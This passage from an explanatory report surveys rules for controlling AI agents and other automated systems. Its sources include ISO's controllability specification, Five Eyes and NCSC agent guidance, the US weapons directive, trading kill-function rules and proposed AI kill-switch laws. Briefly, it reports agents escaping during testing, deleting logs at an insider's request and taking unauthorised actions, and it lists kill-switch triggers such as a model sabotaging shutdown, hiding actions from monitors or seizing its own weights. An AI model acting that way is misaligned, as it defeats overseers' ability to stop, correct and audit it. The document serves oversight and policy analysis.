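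An unsafe system is *out of control* when it cannot receive or carry out feasible instructions, for example because its connection has failed. A sub-agent that keeps paying bills after losing its link to the harness would qualify. A system can also fail without becoming unsafe, as in ISO's example of an AI system that blocks a loan approval because it wrongly predicts that the applicant will not repay.

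In the specification, the *controller* is the person or outside system that intervenes. To be controllable, the AI system must be able to show the controller its state, and to accept and carry out the controller's instructions.

In a *transfer of control*, one controller releases a set of *control points*, such as switches or commands, and another takes them over. Suppose a monitoring program is allowed to lower the invoice agent's limits at night, and a clerk takes over that job in the morning. If both hold the controls at once, the clerk may raise a limit that the program has just lowered. If the program releases the controls before the clerk has logged in, nobody can stop the agent.

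ISO's definition of an intervention's cost includes its side effects and the time, energy and other resources it uses. Ideally, a transfer of control stays within reasonable limits on time and complexity and interrupts the work as little as possible. The cost affects when an operator should step in. If taking over from the invoice agent costs €300 in staff time and late fees, and a fault would cost €5,000, a takeover is worthwhile once the chance of a fault exceeds 6%. If better records cut the cost of a takeover to €100, that threshold falls to 2%.

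The specification describes how to make control possible but not who should exercise it. ISO covers human oversight in a separate draft, *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), whose public enquiry in Germany closed in February 2026.

### Government advice on agents

Voluntary official guidance covers the many company agents that fall outside the EU's high-risk categories. In May 2026 the cyber security agencies of the Five Eyes, an intelligence partnership of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States, published joint guidance in the Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*.

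The guidance explicitly recommends graduated autonomy, in which an organisation starts an agent with limited access, widens it as evaluations allow, and rolls back both access and autonomy after failures. Designers or operators, not the agent, should decide which actions need a person's approval. Agents should not be able to change their own privileges or write to their logs, and a person should have to approve any request by an agent to delete a log.

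In one of the agencies' examples, an agent that installs security updates is allowed to write to files almost anywhere on the company's computers. A malicious insider asks it to install a patch and "clean up the firewall logs." The agent installs the patch and deletes the logs because its permissions allow both. If it had been allowed to write only to the files that updates need, the deletion would have failed even if nobody noticed the trick.

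In another example, similar to the trading order approved under an old limit, a customer-service agent checks its permissions when it starts and then relies on the stored result. An attacker who compromises one of the agent's components can therefore use account functions that should require a fresh check each time. Other weaknesses then let the attacker reach the agents that handle billing and refunds.

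The agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, but acknowledge that agents increasingly operate in critical infrastructure and defence. They list dozens of practices but few ways to measure their success. For example, they recommend lowering an agent's trust score when it behaves unusually, but don't specify a threshold or how quickly the score should fall. TRAP's failure to react to gradual declines showed that these details matter.

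The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which agents took unauthorised actions. According to Infosecurity Magazine, the agency tells organisations not to rely solely on the safeguards built into a model or agent framework, because these may fail or be too weak where the risk is high. The NCSC plans to replace the advice with formal guidance.

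Instructions alone are not enough to constrain an agent. Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* that the NCSC warns an agent may lose important constraints when software compresses a long conversation. The same can happen to a user's ban in Claude Code's auto mode. The NCSC suggests repeating critical instructions and backing them with technical controls.

The NCSC also proposes a simple way to widen an agent's authority in steps without using a trust score. An organisation can run its agents only in office hours at first, when staff are there to watch, and extend the work to nights and weekends once the controls have proved effective.

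An organisation should be able to halt an AI system immediately if something goes wrong, but that sets no specific time limit. More than half of the professionals in ISACA's poll did not know how long a halt would take them.

### Weapons and human judgement

The January 2023 version of US Defense Department Directive 3000.09 covers weapons that, once activated, can choose and attack targets by themselves. It requires designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force".

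The directive does not require a person to approve each attack, and it does not define "appropriate". US officials have defended this flexibility by saying that the right level of human judgement depends on the weapon and the circumstances. A ship under missile attack, for example, may have to fire before anyone could approve each shot. But the wording contains no standard that a tester could measure, and, as Oktenli objects, nothing guarantees that the judgement takes place.

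The directive also sets more concrete requirements. A weapon must complete an attack within the time and area its commander intended, or else break off or request further input. Trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the weapon's status, and follow clear procedures for switching its functions on and off. If an uncrewed platform carrying a semi-autonomous weapon loses contact, the weapon must not attack any target that an authorised operator had not already selected.

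The US Department of Defense requires senior officials to approve most new autonomous weapons before development begins and again before the military fields them. It exempts some kinds, including supervised systems that defend crewed bases and vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. The review covers a weapon's design, but the weapon's authority at any moment also depends on settings its crew can change, as the Patriot missile system's accidental shot in April 2003 showed. A clear display of what the settings allowed in combination might have prevented that shot.

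### Trading rules with numbers in them

Rules for electronic trading are much more exact. They apply to trading software whether or not it uses AI.

Rule 15c3-5 of the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) covers brokers with direct access to a market. Their systems must reject orders that would exceed preset credit or capital limits, as well as orders that look like mistakes because of their price or size or because they duplicate other orders. Brokers must keep these checks under their own control, review them regularly and have their chief executives certify them every year.

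The SEC brought its first case under this rule against Knight. Knight lacked a working control even though the rule was precise, but that precision made the failure easy to establish, because it is clear whether an order above a limit went through.

EU Delegated Regulation 2017/589 requires firms that trade by algorithm to have *kill functionality*, the ability to immediately cancel any or all of their unexecuted orders on every trading venue they use. Firms must also be able to identify the algorithm and the trader or client behind each order, so that staff can stop one program without stopping the others.

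Cancelling orders cannot undo completed trades, so the regulation adds controls that act earlier. Real-time alerts must appear within five seconds of the event. After a preset number of repeated executions, the trading system must switch off until a designated member of staff turns it back on. A suitable limit would probably have stopped Knight's old function long before it made four million trades.

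Regulators can write rules like these because software can compare the price and size of every order with a limit. The output of a system that ranks job applicants is harder to check.

### Matching the rules to controls

The table pairs each requirement with a control that could help meet it. The last column gives the measure, if any, for judging the result.

| Rule | Requirement | Possible control | Measure in the rule |
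|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 14 | Power to disregard, override or reverse an output | Approval gate, with a way to undo actions where possible | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | A stop that ends in a safe state | Block at the target system, then a check of unfinished actions | None |
| AI Act, Article 14 | Awareness of automation bias | Planted errors, with the results shown to the overseer | None |
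| AI Act, Article 26 | Competent overseers with authority | Staff who can narrow or stop the system without asking | None |
| Five Eyes guidance | Autonomy that grows in steps and can shrink again | Authority ceiling, in settings the agent cannot edit | None |
| NCSC advice | An immediate halt | Cutting off credentials, the network and the model | No time in seconds |
| Directive 3000.09 | Appropriate human judgement over force | Consent before an attack, and limits on time and area | Realistic testing, but no level of judgement to reach |
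| SEC Rule 15c3-5 | Rejection of orders above a limit | A limit enforced before the order reaches the market | The broker's own preset limit |
| Regulation 2017/589 | Cancellation of all unexecuted orders, with real-time alerts | A stop that works outside the trading program | Alerts within five seconds |

### Proposals for a kill switch

Some US lawmakers want an emergency stop for the most powerful AI models, in addition to the controls that each company puts on its own agents. Congressman Ted Lieu's *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026) announced the AI Kill Switch Act on 23 July. The bill would require developers to maintain the ability to throttle, suspend or shut down such models, and the Secretary of Homeland Security could order them to use it.

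Under the bill, a company might first have to limit access, reduce computing power or disable one capability, according to Anadolu Agency's *What is the US AI Kill Switch Act*. Suspension and full shutdown would be for graver cases, and every order would have to be proportionate to the danger. The company would carry out the order itself, and officials could then check compliance, for example through audits and inspections. The government would have no direct access to the company's servers, which avoids creating a single switch that controls every model and would be an obvious target for attackers.

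An order could follow if a model sabotaged a shutdown instruction, hid its actions from monitors or gained unauthorised access to its own weights. It could also follow if unintended behaviour caused ten deaths or $100 million in damage. Someone would have to detect the hidden conduct first, which took OpenAI many days in the Hugging Face case.

The bill covers only models that would cost more than $100 million in computing power to develop, from companies that offer the technology to outside users and earn at least $500 million a year from it. As Anadolu Agency describes them, these conditions exclude smaller developers and might not cover an unreleased model, such as one of the two that OpenAI was testing when the agents escaped.

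Senator John Kennedy's AI Emergency Button Act would require a kill switch in any advanced model sold in the United States and let the company decide when to use it. On 16 September Kennedy asked the Senate to fast-track the bill, a step that needed every senator's consent. Anews' *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026) reports that Senator Rand Paul objected. Paul argued that an open-ended mandate could extend to search engines and medical software, and asked whether doctors would have to build a switch into prescription analysis. He proposed a committee to study the risks instead, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

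A shutdown at the developer would stop harmless uses along with dangerous ones. If a hospital and an invoice company use the same model, both lose it. The AI Kill Switch Act partly allows for this, since a developer might have to move dependent services to a backup or an earlier version. The developer also has no practical way to turn off a copy of a model that someone has downloaded and runs on their own computers.

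In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have required developers of certain powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. He objected that a law aimed only at the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might be just as dangerous. The same objection applies to the thresholds in the AI Kill Switch Act.

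On 18 September 2026 Newsom returned to the idea in an executive order. CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* reports that the order gave state officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law, including on independent monitors inside AI companies. The order does not require companies to install a kill switch. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) adds that the recommendations could lead to a special session of the legislature.

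The AI Kill Switch Act was still a proposal in mid-September, when WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026) listed it among several rival bills and the House was about to break until after the November elections. Another of those bills, the Stop Rogue AI Act, would have the federal standards institute develop ways to discover and control AI agents. It may be more useful to an ordinary company, since the Cloud Security Alliance's survey found that unknown agents are common.
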